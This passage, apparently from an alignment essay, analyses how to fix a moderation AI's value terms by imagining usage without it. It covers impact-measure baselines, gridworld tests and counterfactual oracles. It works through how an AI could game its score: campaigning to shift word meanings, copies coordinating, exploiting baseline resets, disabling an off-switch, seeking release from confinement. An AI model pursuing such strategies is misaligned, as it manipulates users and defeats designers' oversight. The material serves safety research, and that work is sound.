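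Demski and Garrabrant don't expect intelligent machines to fail in this way. They use the example because people easily choose the ten, yet nobody can explain in general how people work out what would have happened if they had chosen differently.

Making the AI slightly unsure of its own behaviour avoids the division by zero but can still lead to absurd conclusions. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) describes an agent that can take either $1 or $100. A cosmic ray has a tiny chance of reversing its choice, and the agent must then pay $1,000 for a medical check-up. If the agent expects to take the $1, it infers that it would take the $100 only if a ray had hit it, for a net loss of $900, so it takes the $1. Similarly, a moderation AI that expected to fall silent only if its data centre burned down would imagine how people talk about harassment just after a large fire.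 This is a good reason to attribute the imagined absence to something as trivial as noise in a wire.

The AI could also learn about inaction by staying silent at random. Demski and Garrabrant have doubts about this too, and give the example of someone applying to be a security guard, whose interviewer is an excellent judge of character. A theft committed at random might do the applicant little harm, because the interviewer could not have predicted it, but a disposition to steal would lose them the job. Similarly, if the AI is silent for one random day, the designer learns only how people talk on a day without it when they have heard from it on all the other days. They might talk quite differently if it had never said anything.

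The designer can avoid the logical trap by separating the AI's policy from the rest of the world model in advance. Demski and Garrabrant point out that these problems look easy from outside because anyone who describes one has already separated the agent from the world, so different actions can be substituted. The policy counterfactual relies on such a separation. Its world model takes a policy as an input, so the AI can calculate the results of the default policy without asking whether it would ever follow that policy. The forum post *A possible resolution to spurious counterfactuals* makes the related point that an agent should not infer how good an option is from having chosen it.

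More recent work has examined agents that don't separate themselves from the world in this way. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) study AIXI, a theoretical model of an ideal learning agent, concentrating on a variant that predicts its own actions together with its observations, as if both came from a single source. Critics often say AIXI fails as a model of an agent inside its own world, and Wyeth and Hutter set out to define these failures precisely and prove that they occur. A designer who separates the AI from the world by hand avoids some of these problems but has to decide exactly what to remove.

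### Three ways to imagine doing nothing

Yudkowsky and Soares compare three ways in which an agent can imagine behaving differently. The simplest is to condition on the different behavior. For inaction, this means the AI considers what else it would believe if it learned that it had not acted. Its beliefs about everything that usually goes along with its inaction then change too, whether or not the inaction caused it.

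The AI can instead intervene on the physical act. It supposes that it stayed silent, works out what that would have changed, and leaves everything else as it was.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue for a third method, intervening on the output of the decision procedure. They treat an agent's choice as the output of a mathematical function. If the agent imagines a different output, it must also imagine changes in everything else that depends on that function, including the behaviour of its copies and the forecasts of anyone who predicted it accurately. They compare this to two working calculators on opposite sides of the world, both adding 6288 and 1048. It makes little sense to imagine one showing a different sum while the other still shows 7336. But if both calculators happen to be pink, it is easy to imagine one being green while the other stays pink.

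The three methods can give different answers about a word. Suppose ten platforms run copies of the same moderation program, and all ten copies campaign for the narrow meaning of "harassment" by mentioning mostly threats in their explanations. Before the launch, the editors of a popular style guide studied the program, correctly predicted the campaign, and narrowed their entry for "harassment" to match. Suppose also that only a court order against automated moderation is likely to silence a copy, and that such an order would silence all ten and set off a public argument about free speech. One of the copies now calculates how people would have used the word if that copy had been silent.

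| Method | What the copy imagines | Chance of narrow meaning (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|
| Conditioning on silence | A court order has silenced all ten copies, the style guide has its narrow entry, and people are arguing about free speech | 0.5 |
| Intervening on the physical act | This copy is silent, the other nine are campaigning, and the style guide has its narrow entry | 0.7 |
| Intervening on the decision procedure's output | All ten copies are silent, and the editors predicted this and left their entry alone | 0.2 |

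Conditioning makes the answer depend on why a copy might fall silent, and that reason has little to do with the AI's influence. Armstrong and Levinstein use conditioning in their definition for simplicity, but note that a counterfactual might better isolate what the AI causes. The difference is small with their noisy wire because the noise has no other connection with the rest of the world.

Intervening on one copy's physical act removes that copy's influence but leaves the influence of the other nine. It can also bring back the motive to campaign, because each copy can change the others' anchors even though it can't change its own. If no copy campaigns, each can expect 5.2, as in the original moderation example. If all ten campaign, each loses 1 by doing so but can still expect 0.3 × 4 + 0.7 × 10 − 1 = 7.2.

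Whether the copies campaign depends on how they make decisions. A copy that considers only what its own act causes will not campaign, because it would lose 1 and gain nothing. But the copies run the same program and will all decide alike. If they take this into account, as Yudkowsky and Soares think they should, they will campaign. A designer who uses this anchor therefore has to know how the AI reasons about its copies.

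Intervening on the output of the decision procedure avoids this, because it removes the whole group's campaign from every copy's anchor. It also removes the influence of the accurate prediction. But a function's output for a given input is a mathematical fact, so imagining a different output means imagining something logically impossible. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that there is no satisfactory general account of how to do this, and they describe finding out what depends on the function as perhaps the largest open problem for their theory.

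The hard cases for a moderation AI would be partial ones. A later version of the program may decide most cases the same way but some differently. Another company's model may have learned from this program's published explanations. The editors of the style guide may have guessed right by luck. Demski and Garrabrant report the idea that an agent's control over similar agents should fall off sharply as they become less similar, then ask how that would work.

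*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) develops a related approach for groups of agents. Game theory normally tests a change in one agent's behaviour while holding the others' behaviour fixed, but the paper includes possible links between agents in the calculation. With these links included, mutual cooperation can be stable in a one-off prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other if the other's choice is fixed. But the definition of stability assumes that everyone has already agreed on a method for evaluating what would have happened, so the designer of a moderation AI still has to choose one.

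A designer could intervene on many physical acts at once by listing every running copy of the program and imagining them all silent. This requires no theory of impossible worlds. But the style guide's narrow entry would remain unless the imagined silence began before the editors studied the program.

### Whose absence counts

Even a complete list of copies covers only one program. Without it, the platform would probably have bought another company's. Suppose the rival AI would also have found the narrow meaning easier, and its campaign for that meaning would have narrowed the word with probability 0.9. Then even in an imagined world without the first AI's influence, "harassment" means almost the same as it would have after the first AI's own campaign.

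Two rival AIs running side by side could exploit this if each one's anchor removes only that AI. Each would campaign, which would narrow the word's meaning in the other's imagined world, and each could then expect 8.4, the same as an AI with no anchor gets from campaigning. Unlike copies, the rivals might have to agree to this first, because neither gains from its own campaign.

To prevent this, the designer can give each AI an anchor that removes both AIs. In a different setting, Armstrong and Levinstein describe two AIs that each ignore the other. A laser has to deflect an asteroid, and one AI supplies the horizontal coordinate while the other supplies the vertical one. Each AI's objective covers only worlds in which the other is off. In those worlds the laser misses whatever the AI does, so supplying a correct coordinate has little impact and the objective allows it. Both AIs are actually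 on, so the laser hits the asteroid.

Requiring each AI to act as if the other were off fails if the AIs are robots that can see each other, because each can see the other moving. Fixing the meaning of value terms by counterfactual usage avoids this problem, because the AI only calculates what people would have said if both systems had been off. It can still believe that both are running.

The designer could go further and remove all of the developer's models. This is easy to state and covers later versions of the same program, but rival companies' models could still take their place. Removing all AI would prevent that, but the designer would have to decide what counts as AI. Spam filters, autocomplete and the software that ranks people's feeds all affect which words people see. Without them, people might use quite different platforms and suffer different kinds of abuse, and they would notice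 that much more than the moderator was missing.

A narrower option is to remove every system whose score depends on what "harassment" means, since these systems have an incentive to change that meaning. This would leave the influence of a general chatbot that uses the word loosely, which could be considerable if many people talk to it. The designer would also have to find out how other companies score their systems, which they may not disclose.

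The post *Underspecification of Oracle AI* reaches a similar conclusion about AIs that only answer questions, arguing that their safety depends on exactly which counterfactual they use and on how several of them interact. It adds that the counterfactuals people have some idea how to implement are less safe than some that nobody knows how to implement.

Armstrong and Levinstein's noisy wire has the same limitation. One company can put such a wire in front of its own system, and if it runs ten copies, it can connect all ten to the same wire. But if every company uses a separate source of noise, then when one company's wire fails, the other companies' systems will almost always be running. The companies would have to agree to share one source for a single physical event to represent the absence of all their systems.

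## Choosing the baseline: launch, continuous inaction or the latest step

After deciding what counts as inaction, a designer must also choose when the imagined inaction begins. The moderation AI could compare the actual world with one in which it had done nothing since launch, or with one in which it had behaved as it actually did until yesterday and then stopped. The word "harassment" may mean different things in those two imagined worlds.

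Researchers first faced this choice in work on impact measures, which penalise an AI for changing the world more than its task requires. If a robot has to carry a box across a room, nobody can list everything it should leave alone, so the designer penalises change in general. The designer then needs a baseline, an imagined course of events against which to measure the change. Armstrong and Levinstein's early impact measure used a world in which the AI never started.

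### Three baselines

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the agent this total reward at each step:

r − β × d(s, s′)

Here r is the reward for the task, s is the actual state of the world, and s′ is the baseline state. The function d measures how far the two states differ, and β sets the weight of the penalty. The researchers compare three choices of s′:

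- the starting state, which is the world as it was when the agent began
- the inaction baseline, which is the world as it would be now if the agent had never done anything
- the stepwise inaction baseline, which is the world as it would be now if the agent had done nothing in place of its latest action

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) introduced the stepwise baseline in *Conservative Agency*. They point out that each baseline assumes something different about how the world comes to suit people. The starting-state baseline assumes that the world was already in good order when the agent arrived. The inaction baseline assumes that other processes would have put things in order without the agent, and the stepwise baseline assumes that those processes keep adjusting to what the agent does.

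For a value term, the launch baseline is how people used the term when the AI was launched, the continuous inaction baseline is how usage would have developed without the AI, and the latest-step baseline is usage as it develops while people live with the AI.

### What the gridworld tests found

Krakovna and colleagues tested the baselines in gridworlds, small simulated worlds made of squares. In the Sushi test, a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry person, who eats it if it reaches the end. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal square and can get there just as quickly whether or not it takes the dish off the belt. In the Vase test, the belt carries a vase that will break if it reaches the end, and the agent earns 50 points for taking the vase off the belt.

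The researchers trained each agent by Q-learning for 10,000 episodes. They tried several values of β and kept the one that worked best. The table shows what the agents learned under a penalty called relative reachability, which measures how much harder it is to reach other states of the world from the current state than from the baseline state. This version also counts delays in reaching a state.

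| Baseline | Sushi test | Vase test |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Takes the dish off the belt | Saves the vase |
| Inaction since the start | Leaves the dish alone | Saves the vase, then puts it back on the belt |
| Stepwise inaction | Leaves the dish alone | Saves the vase |

With the starting-state baseline, the agent is penalised for any irreversible change, whoever causes it. Eating the dish is irreversible, so the agent takes it to stop anyone eating it. Krakovna and colleagues call this interference. On their scale, where 1 is the desired behaviour and 0 the undesired one, this agent scored 0. An agent with no penalty scored 0.8, so the penalty caused the interference.

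The agent that puts the vase back is offsetting, or undoing its own work. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so after the rescue the agent is penalized at every step for as long as the vase stays whole. Once it has collected its 50 points, it does better to let the vase break. Under the stepwise baseline, it is penalized for the rescue only once and gains nothing by reversing it.

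Turner and colleagues found the same pattern with another penalty, attainable utility preservation, which measures how much an action changes the agent's ability to pursue a set of other goals. With a stepwise baseline, the agent passed all five gridworld tests. When they used the starting state as the baseline instead, the agent blocked a pallet that was moving towards a person. With inaction since the start as the baseline, the agent rescued a vase and then put it back on the belt.

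*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) gives an agent extra reward for keeping possible later tasks achievable. Without a baseline, the agent took the sushi in every episode, because some later task might need it. With a baseline, the extra reward excluded tasks that would have become impossible even if the agent had done nothing, and the agent left the sushi alone. When a small neural network estimated the extra reward, the agent interfered 0.64 times per episode without the baseline and 0.05 times with it.

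The researchers built these worlds to bring out particular failures, so the tests show that a baseline can cause a failure but are weak evidence of how often it would do so elsewhere. The agents in the 2018 tests also had a perfect model of what would happen if they did nothing, and nobody has such a model of a language community.

### Effects that take time

The stepwise baseline did best in these tests, and researchers still use it. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025), for example, uses this baseline because it penalises each action only once and never penalises doing nothing.

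The simplest form of the stepwise baseline misses delayed effects. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent that drops a vase from a tall building. By the time the vase hits the ground, it would break no matter what the agent did in the latest step, so the baseline includes the broken vase.

Turner and colleagues describe an agent that will be shut down unless it disables an off-switch within two steps. The penalty depends on the agent's ability to pursue the goal of staying on. If the agent does nothing in the first step, it can still disable the switch in the second, so disabling it at once seems to change very little, and the penalty is 1. If disabling the switch were instead compared with being shut down, the penalty would be 250, given how heavily their experiments weight the future.

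The usual remedy is a forward simulation, in which the agent compares what would happen if it took the action and then did nothing with what would happen if it did nothing from the start of the step. In Turner and colleagues' test, an agent without this simulation disabled the off-switch, while an agent with it did not.

Forward simulation also has limits. Turner and colleagues compare the two futures at a single later moment. Krakovna and colleagues object that this misses anything that happens afterwards, and their formula adds up the differences at all later steps. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) describes another problem. The simulated agent does nothing after its first action, so it can jump but can't prepare to land. Similarly, a moderation AI would be penalized for publishing a one-sided example today even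 if it planned to publish the balancing example tomorrow.

The future-tasks paper describes a failure that forward simulation doesn't fix. An agent has to open the front door to go to the shop, and if it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The simulation predicts this, so the agent is penalized when it opens the door. But that penalty applies whether or not the agent then closes the door. Once it is outside, the vase would break by default, so the agent gains nothing by preventing it. Krakovna and colleagues therefore recommend running the baseline from the start, which gives the agent a reason to close the door.

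Closing the door is itself a useful kind of offsetting. The researchers suggest allowing all offsetting and using the task reward to discourage the harmful kind, for example by rewarding the agent for every moment the rescued vase is intact. Lindner and colleagues object that many tasks have no clear end, and that an agent which keeps collecting reward after it has finished has a reason to avoid being switched off. They consider the offsetting problem unsolved and call for a new baseline.

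### Which failures carry over to meanings

An impact penalty penalizes the agent for the difference between the actual state and the baseline state, so the agent gains by reducing that difference, whoever caused it. A counterfactual anchor uses the baseline only to determine what a word means. If people start using "harassment" in a new way, anchoring an AI to usage at launch doesn't by itself give it a reason to interfere, because its score doesn't depend on current usage. Anchoring it to how people would have used the word without it likewise doesn't by itself give it a reason to offset its own accidental influence on the word.

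Both problems return if the designer tries to protect the word from accidental influence by penalizing changes in usage. Suppose the designer deducts 2 points if usage at the end of the period differs from usage at launch. The word has a 0.2 probability of narrowing without the AI's influence, so the AI expects to lose 0.4 points. It would give up anything less than that to persuade people to keep the broad meaning. The AI would then be resisting ordinary changes in language, as the gridworld agent resisted the diner.

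A penalty measured against inaction since launch could lead to offsetting. Suppose the AI explains to users that a coordinated pile-on by strangers is harassment even if each message is polite. Many users adopt this sense of the word and send in useful reports. Once the AI has dealt with the reports, it can reduce its penalty by talking users out of it.

Delayed effects are a problem for defining a word by how people would use it without the AI, because words change meaning slowly. If an AI campaigns in March to narrow a word's meaning, the change may not show in general usage until December. By then, people would use the narrow meaning even if the AI had stopped acting the day before, so the stepwise baseline counts it as usage without the AI, although the AI's earlier campaign caused it.

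### The moderation example under each baseline

No published test covers value terms, but the figures of the moderation example are enough to calculate what each baseline would do. The calculation makes these assumptions:

- "Harassment" has the broad meaning at launch.
- The designer scores the AI once, at the end of the period, by the meaning that the baseline supplies.
- The AI plans with that final score in view and learns the meaning in time to act on it.
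- The campaign has its effect before the latest step, and one step of silence is too short for usage to recover.

| Baseline | Chance of narrow meaning without campaign | Chance of narrow meaning with campaign | Value without campaign | Value with campaign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usage at launch | 0 | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| Inaction since launch | 0.2 | 0.2 | 5.2 | 4.2 |
| Inaction from the latest step | 0.2 | 0.9 | 5.2 | 8.4 |

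With either baseline that starts at launch, the AI loses 1 by campaigning. With the stepwise baseline, it gains 3.2, the same as with no anchor. So the stepwise baseline, which did best in the gridworld tests, is the worst of the three for fixing a meaning. It did well in those tests because it treats the agent's earlier actions as settled, but this also lets an AI gain from having changed a word.

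The AI expects 5.2 under inaction since launch, rather than 4, only because the word's meaning might narrow by itself and leave the AI with an easier task. The higher number therefore doesn't make inaction since launch the better baseline.

The result for the stepwise baseline assumes that the AI plans for the meaning the word will have later. If it instead judged every plan by the word's meaning at the moment of planning, then at launch it would expect 4 without the campaign and 3 with it, so it wouldn't campaign. But it would expect its later self to pursue a different goal if the word narrowed, and it would give up some value now to prevent that. An agent that would accept a loss to restrict its own later choices is called time-inconsistent.

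Impact penalties can be time-inconsistent too. *Why is the impact penalty time-inconsistent?* traces the problem to penalties that depend on the best policy the agent could follow, rather than to resetting the baseline every turn. A stepwise AI that plans for its final score would fit this finding, since its earlier and later preferences agree. It campaigns at the start and still approves of the result at the end.

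A designer could keep the stepwise baseline and add a penalty for the shift in meaning that a forward simulation predicts. The campaign gains the AI 3.2 points and raises the probability of the narrow meaning by 0.7, so the penalty for a full shift from 0 to 1 would have to exceed 3.2 / 0.7, or about 4.6 points. If the simulation stopped too early and predicted only half of the shift, the penalty would have to be twice as high.

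It is generally hard to set the weight of such a penalty. Lindner and colleagues warn that a designer who starts with a heavy penalty and lowers it in steps may go straight from an AI that does nothing to one that is unsafe. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) adjusts the weight while the system runs, and guarantees a limit on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. The method still measures change from a baseline action that the designer has to choose. For a value term, somebody would also have to notice the undesirable outcome, and people who have adopted a new meaning may not see it as undesirable.

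The shift is also hard to measure. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) argues that existing impact measures are difficult to apply to advanced agents because the measures require the state of the world to be observable. The moderation AI can read what people post on its platform, but it can't observe how they use the word at work or at home.

### Resetting the baseline at intervals

A designer might look for a compromise, since usage at launch becomes outdated and the latest step can be manipulated. In *Low-impact agency*, Naiff and Goel (2023) consider using a window of fixed length. The agent compares its plan for the window with doing nothing during that window, and the next window starts from the state the world is in by then. Within a window, the agent still has a reason to undo its own side effects, such as by closing a door it opened. It has no reason to reverse changes from long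 ago. Naiff and Goel think reversing them could cause severe harm because people may have made decisions based on them.

For a value term, the window lets the AI gain from manipulation again. Suppose the campaign's effect and the value the AI gives up to run it both build up evenly over the period, and the designer resets the baseline once, halfway through. The AI campaigns until the reset and then stops. It gives up 0.5 and raises the probability of the narrow meaning from 0.2 to 0.55, so its expected value is 0.45 × 4 + 0.55 × 10 − 0.5 = 6.8, against 5.2 without the campaign. If the period is a year and the designer resets the baseline every month, the AI campaigns for eleven months and its expected value is about 8.1.

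Vika (2020), in *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests restarting the imagined inaction whenever the agent earns a reward. After the agent has rescued the vase, the baseline starts from a world with a whole vase, so the agent has no reason to put it back. This works for tasks with rare rewards. But a moderation AI might earn a reward for every case it handles, and its baseline would then restart so often that it would be almost the same as the stepwise baseline.

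Resets would be safer if the designer scored each interval separately and the AI cared only about the current one. A campaign to change how people use the value terms would then not help the AI, because the current interval's anchor ignores everything it has done since the interval began. But this depends on the AI really not caring about later intervals. If the developer trains it on results from many intervals, training may reinforce habits that raise its scores in later ones. An AI that considers that its successors will make similar decisions could also campaign for their benefit, as the copies on different platforms did for one another.

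A company can also reset the baseline without meaning to. Suppose it replaces its moderation model every six months and sets each model's baseline as how people would have used a value term if that model had never run. Each new baseline then includes any change the previous model caused in how people use the term. To prevent this, the designer has to set the baseline at the first model's launch and assume that neither that model nor any later one ever ran.

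### How the imagined world drifts away

If the designer never resets the baseline, the AI has to imagine an ever longer history that didn't happen. Small differences grow over time. Naiff and Goel give the example that lifting a finger might eventually alter the weather and delay a conception by seconds, so that a different person is born. Twenty years after launch, many of the young adults in the imagined world would be people who never existed in the real one.

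Lindner and colleagues explain that in a chaotic environment, almost any action leads to a world very unlike the baseline, so an impact penalty is large for everything the agent does. If the designer weights the penalty heavily, the agent does nothing, but if it is weighted lightly, the agent can cause real damage, because the penalty doesn't distinguish damage from harmless changes. As a possible remedy, they suggest comparing probabilities averaged over all the disturbances the agent didn't cause, instead of comparing two particular histories.

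The policy counterfactual already averages in this way, since it depends on how likely each meaning would have been. A passing change in the weather therefore makes little difference to the anchor. But the average becomes less informative over the years. Suppose the prevailing meaning of "harassment" has a 10% chance each year of switching between broad and narrow, in either direction. If the broad meaning prevails at the start, the probability that the no-AI usage is narrow is 0.1 after one year, about 0.34 after five, 0.45 after ten and 0.49 after twenty.

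By then the AI gives the two meanings almost equal weight, and waiting longer doesn't change that. It therefore pursues a mixture of two goals, even though speakers in the imagined world would have only one of the two meanings in mind, however their history had gone.

The future-tasks paper gives a reason to prefer a particular history over an average. Suppose a person has a 10% chance of walking into a room and knocking over a vase. The agent shouldn't stop the person when this happens, and it shouldn't break the vase itself when it doesn't. An average over both possibilities doesn't distinguish between these cases. Krakovna and colleagues would like the baseline to have the same chance events as the actual world, but they don't see how to arrange this outside a simulation.

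To estimate how people would have used a word without the AI, the designer could try to hold fixed the events that the AI didn't affect, such as a court ruling soon after launch. This becomes harder with time. After ten years, a court may hear arguments from people who learned the word on the AI's platform, so its ruling would no longer be independent of the AI. The designer then has to choose between an average over possible histories, which contains little information, and a single history based on guesses.

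### Default policies other than inaction

The imagined behaviour can be something other than inaction. Researchers on impact measures consider alternatives mainly because doing nothing can be dangerous. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent driving on a winding road. At every moment, the car will crash if the agent does nothing, so the agent gets no penalty for spilling coffee in a car that would have been wrecked anyway. They suggest following the road as the default, though they find this hard to define without reference to the task. Lindner and colleagues add that starting the baseline earlier doesn't always help, because the agent may have taken over from a human driver when the car was already moving.

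If a moderation AI replaces a team of human moderators, as it usually does, inaction since launch means a platform that suddenly has no moderation. This scenario is hypothetical, so nobody would suffer from it, but it could be a poor guide to what "harassment" means. Users might leave, or talk about only the most extreme forms of harassment. The obvious alternative is to imagine that the human team had carried on.

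*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes a related default that Kosoy proposed in a 2021 blog post. Kosoy considers an agent that can hand any decision over to a human, and the baseline is the performance of an agent that always does so. Kosoy uses this baseline to judge performance, but a designer could also fix a word's meaning by using the policy of always handing decisions over. The no-AI usage would then be how people would have used the word if human moderators had decided every case.

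An advantage of this default is that the platform has records of how its human moderators worked and how users responded. But whoever writes the moderators' handbook again has some control over the AI's goal, and a company that pays moderators by the hour has a financial reason to prefer a narrow definition.

In a comment on Vika's post, Turner suggests training a "dumber" policy to represent what normally happens and using it in place of inaction. For a value term, how that policy is trained matters more than how capable it is. If the developer trains it on the same harassment score, its explanations may also favour the narrow meaning, and the anchor would then contain a weaker version of the campaign it was meant to exclude.

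The parties could also settle the default by agreement. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), a paper on insuring AI agents' actions, measures side effects against doing nothing or against a neutral action named in a contract. A written default leaves less room for argument after something goes wrong, but the contract also has to list which parts of the world count. The paper's examples include financial ledgers, databases and messages to third parties. A contract limited to those would cover each message the moderation AI sent but not a change in a word's meaning.

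Krakovna and colleagues say that a baseline should represent what happens by default, and doesn't have to be safe or effective. This makes sense for an impact measure, which has to separate the agent's effects from everyone else's. A designer who anchors a value term needs more from the default, because the AI will adopt the meaning that the default produces. The continued work of a human team is usually a better default than silence, provided that someone has checked how the team's handbook affects its use of the word.

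### Recognising an unsuitable baseline

A designer who cannot inspect the AI's reasoning may still see signs of an unsuitable baseline in the AI's behavior. None of the signs below is conclusive, because each can have another cause.

| Baseline | Failure | Visible sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usage at launch | The AI keeps to a meaning that people have given up | Users who never dealt with the AI also find its decisions outdated | Use inaction since launch |
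| Usage at launch, with a penalty for changes in usage | Interference: the AI resists ordinary changes in language | The AI corrects users who adopt a new sense of the word | Penalise only changes that the AI causes |
| Inaction since launch | The imagined world drifts until it says little about the word | The AI's probabilities for the meanings level off and new evidence barely moves them | Hold fixed the events that the AI could not have affected |
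| Inaction since launch, with a penalty for changes in usage | Offsetting: the AI undoes useful influence | The AI teaches a distinction and later argues against it | Exempt the explanations that the task requires |
| Inaction from the latest step | The AI profits from its past influence | Harassment scores improve while the number of pile-ons stays the same | Date the baseline from the first launch |
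| Inaction since the latest reset | The AI influences usage before each reset | One-sided explanations become common before resets and stop after the last one | Remove the AI's earlier influence at each reset, or stop resetting |

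## Sampling the counterfactual by withholding the AI's answers

The anchors described so far depend on a model of how people would have used a word without the AI. Nobody can check such a model directly, because nobody can observe what would have happened. A designer can get some evidence by sometimes withholding the AI's answers at random, which gives a sample of what people do without them.

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, apply this idea to an oracle, an AI that only answers questions but can still influence the world because people act on its answers. They make the deliberately pessimistic assumption that at least one possible answer would lead people to release the oracle from its confinement, which would bring it the highest possible reward. A reward-maximising oracle would then give such an answer to any question. Always shutting the oracle down without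 reading its answers would remove this incentive, but would also remove any incentive to be accurate.

### How the counterfactual oracle works

Their solution, the counterfactual oracle, earns a reward only when nobody reads its answer. It works as follows:

1. The operators ask about a quantity F that a machine can measure later, such as a company's share price in three months.
2. The oracle gives an answer, o.
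3. With some small probability, a random erasure event occurs.
4. If there is no erasure, the oracle gets a reward of 0 and the operators shut it down. Only then do they read the answer.
5. If there is an erasure, nobody ever reads the answer. An automatic system stores it, waits for the outcome and scores the answer against it.

The reward is therefore

R = I × S(F, o)

where I is 1 if an erasure event occurs and 0 if not, and S is the scoring rule. The oracle's expected reward is the probability of erasure multiplied by its expected score given erasure. The oracle can't change that probability, so its best answer is the one that would score best in an erasure event, however rare such events are.

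For that answer to be honest, S must be a proper scoring rule, which means that the highest expected score comes from reporting the expected value of F. A common example is S = −(F − o)², which deducts the square of the error. If m is the expected value of F given erasure, then

expected score given erasure = −(variance of F) − (m − o)²

The variance measures how widely F is spread around m. Nobody reads the answer o in an erasure event, so o can't change m or the variance. It affects only the last term, which is 0 when o = m and negative otherwise. The oracle therefore reports m, its expected value of F if nobody reads the answer.

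In the moderation example, let F be 1 if "harassment" has the narrow meaning at the end of the period and 0 if it has the broad one. Without the AI, the probability of the narrow meaning is 0.2. A counterfactual oracle that answers 0.2 has an expected score of −0.16, and one that answers 0.9 has an expected score of −0.65. An ordinary oracle is scored on answers that people have read, so if announcing "1" were enough to make everyone adopt the narrow meaning, that answer would earn a perfect score of 0.

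The oracle must not be able to influence the random device. Under this scoring rule, no scored answer earns more than 0, so an oracle that could prevent erasures would gain by doing so. If the designer added a constant to make the scores positive, the oracle would instead gain by causing erasures.

### The test with 26 companies

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the design on a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody saw the predictions, the profits ranged from 25 for the first company to 0 for the last. If people saw a prediction, the company's profit was 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the prediction. For example, if the network predicted 6 for a company that would otherwise have earned 6, the company earned 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8.

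The network learned only from erased episodes, and its error on those fell to zero. Once it had learned the undisturbed profits, however, the actual profit exceeded every published prediction by 30%. An oracle scored on its published predictions would have answered 10.5 for the company in the example and been exactly right, because 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5.

An investor would want the second oracle, but someone fixing the meaning of a word would want the first, because 6 is what would have happened without the answer. The test shows that a network can learn this figure from erased episodes alone, in a world where the undisturbed profits never change and scores arrive immediately. It provides little evidence about manipulation, because the network was too simple to plan any.

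### Asking how people will use a word

A designer could ask a counterfactual oracle how people will use "harassment" in five years and give the answer to the moderation AI as its definition. The designer must first make the question precise. Armstrong and O'Rourke use the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work, which is useful only if someone tests the treatment when an erasure occurs. For a word, the designer might write 200 short descriptions of incidents now and define F as the share of them that most people in a random sample will call harassment in five years. Someone must then run that survey whenever an erasure occurs.

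Erasing the forecast removes only the forecast's influence. The moderation AI's decisions and explanations still reach users, so a campaign for the narrow meaning works even when the forecast is erased. If the campaign raises the probability of that meaning from 0.2 to 0.9, an accurate oracle will report 0.9. The moderation AI then gains 3.2 from its campaign, the same as it would with no anchor.

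The erasure therefore has to cover everything the AI tells people. Suppose it gives 1,000 answers and each is erased independently with probability 0.01. The probability that all of them are erased is 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰, so this will never happen. When one answer is erased, people still read about 989 of the other 999.

A single erasure event that covers all 1,000 answers keeps the probability at 0.01. Armstrong and O'Rourke describe such an event for an oracle that answers several questions, with the reward

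R = I × (S(F₁, o₁) + S(F₂, o₂) + … + S(Fₘ, oₘ))

Withholding the AI's answers was proposed as a way to get more answers from one oracle. For a question about how people use a term, it is the only way to observe what people say when they have read none of the answers.

The AI then has to stay silent for as long as the question takes to resolve, which here is five years. A company that runs one five-year period after another, each with a 1% chance of erasure, will wait 500 years on average for its first scored answer. If the company raises the chance to 50%, the average wait falls to ten years, but users spend half the time without the AI.

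Running the scheme in 1,000 communities at once would be faster. The AI would withhold its answers in about ten of them in the first period, so the company would have about ten scores after five years. But people in those communities would pick up the narrow meaning from people in the other 990. Shorter periods don't solve the problem either. Withholding answers for a month removes only a month of the AI's influence, so it has the same weakness as a baseline that starts from the latest step.

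### When people ask again

Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against putting the same question to a second oracle after an erasure. If the first oracle predicts that this will happen, its answer will describe a world in which people have read the second oracle's answer, but the operators wanted to know what would happen if nobody read either answer.

This rule is hard to keep. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* points out that operators will want an answer to every question, so they are likely to rephrase one whose answer was erased. The answers to related questions can also reveal what the erased answer contained. Either way, the oracle learns from a world that its own predictions have influenced.

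The operators can commit in advance not to ask the question again until the score arrives. For a question about a word, everyone with access to the system would have to hold off for five years. This would be better than having the oracle assume that all its later answers will be erased too, because it would then predict the behaviour of people who keep asking and never get a reply, and who might talk mostly about that.

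### When several oracles learn from each other

Even if one company follows these rules, another company's oracle may be answering the same question. Suppose a second counterfactual oracle, with separate erasure events, also predicts the profits of the 26 companies. When an erasure hides the first oracle's prediction, investors usually still read the second's. The company that would have earned 6 then earns 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × the second prediction.

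If the second oracle starts by predicting 6, the first learns to predict 7.8. The second then learns to predict 8.88, the first 9.53, and so on, until both reach 10.5, the self-confirming prediction that the design was meant to avoid. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* describes the same process with two laboratories that both ask about semiconductor prices, and argues that such a group of oracles in effect searches for self-confirming predictions.

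As with the noisy wire, the two companies could prevent this by agreeing to share one random device. Both oracles would then learn to predict 6.

Training an oracle to predict a world in which no oracle can exist would remove the need for an agreement. But nobody can sample that world by erasing answers, and *Underspecification of Oracle AI* concedes that nobody knows how to train an oracle to predict it. The post also considers imagining a world where the oracle is replaced with a simpler system that always gives the same probabilities. For a value term, this has the same drawback as other substitutes for a silent AI, because the simpler system's forecasts would also influence how people use the term.

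### Messages from the erased world

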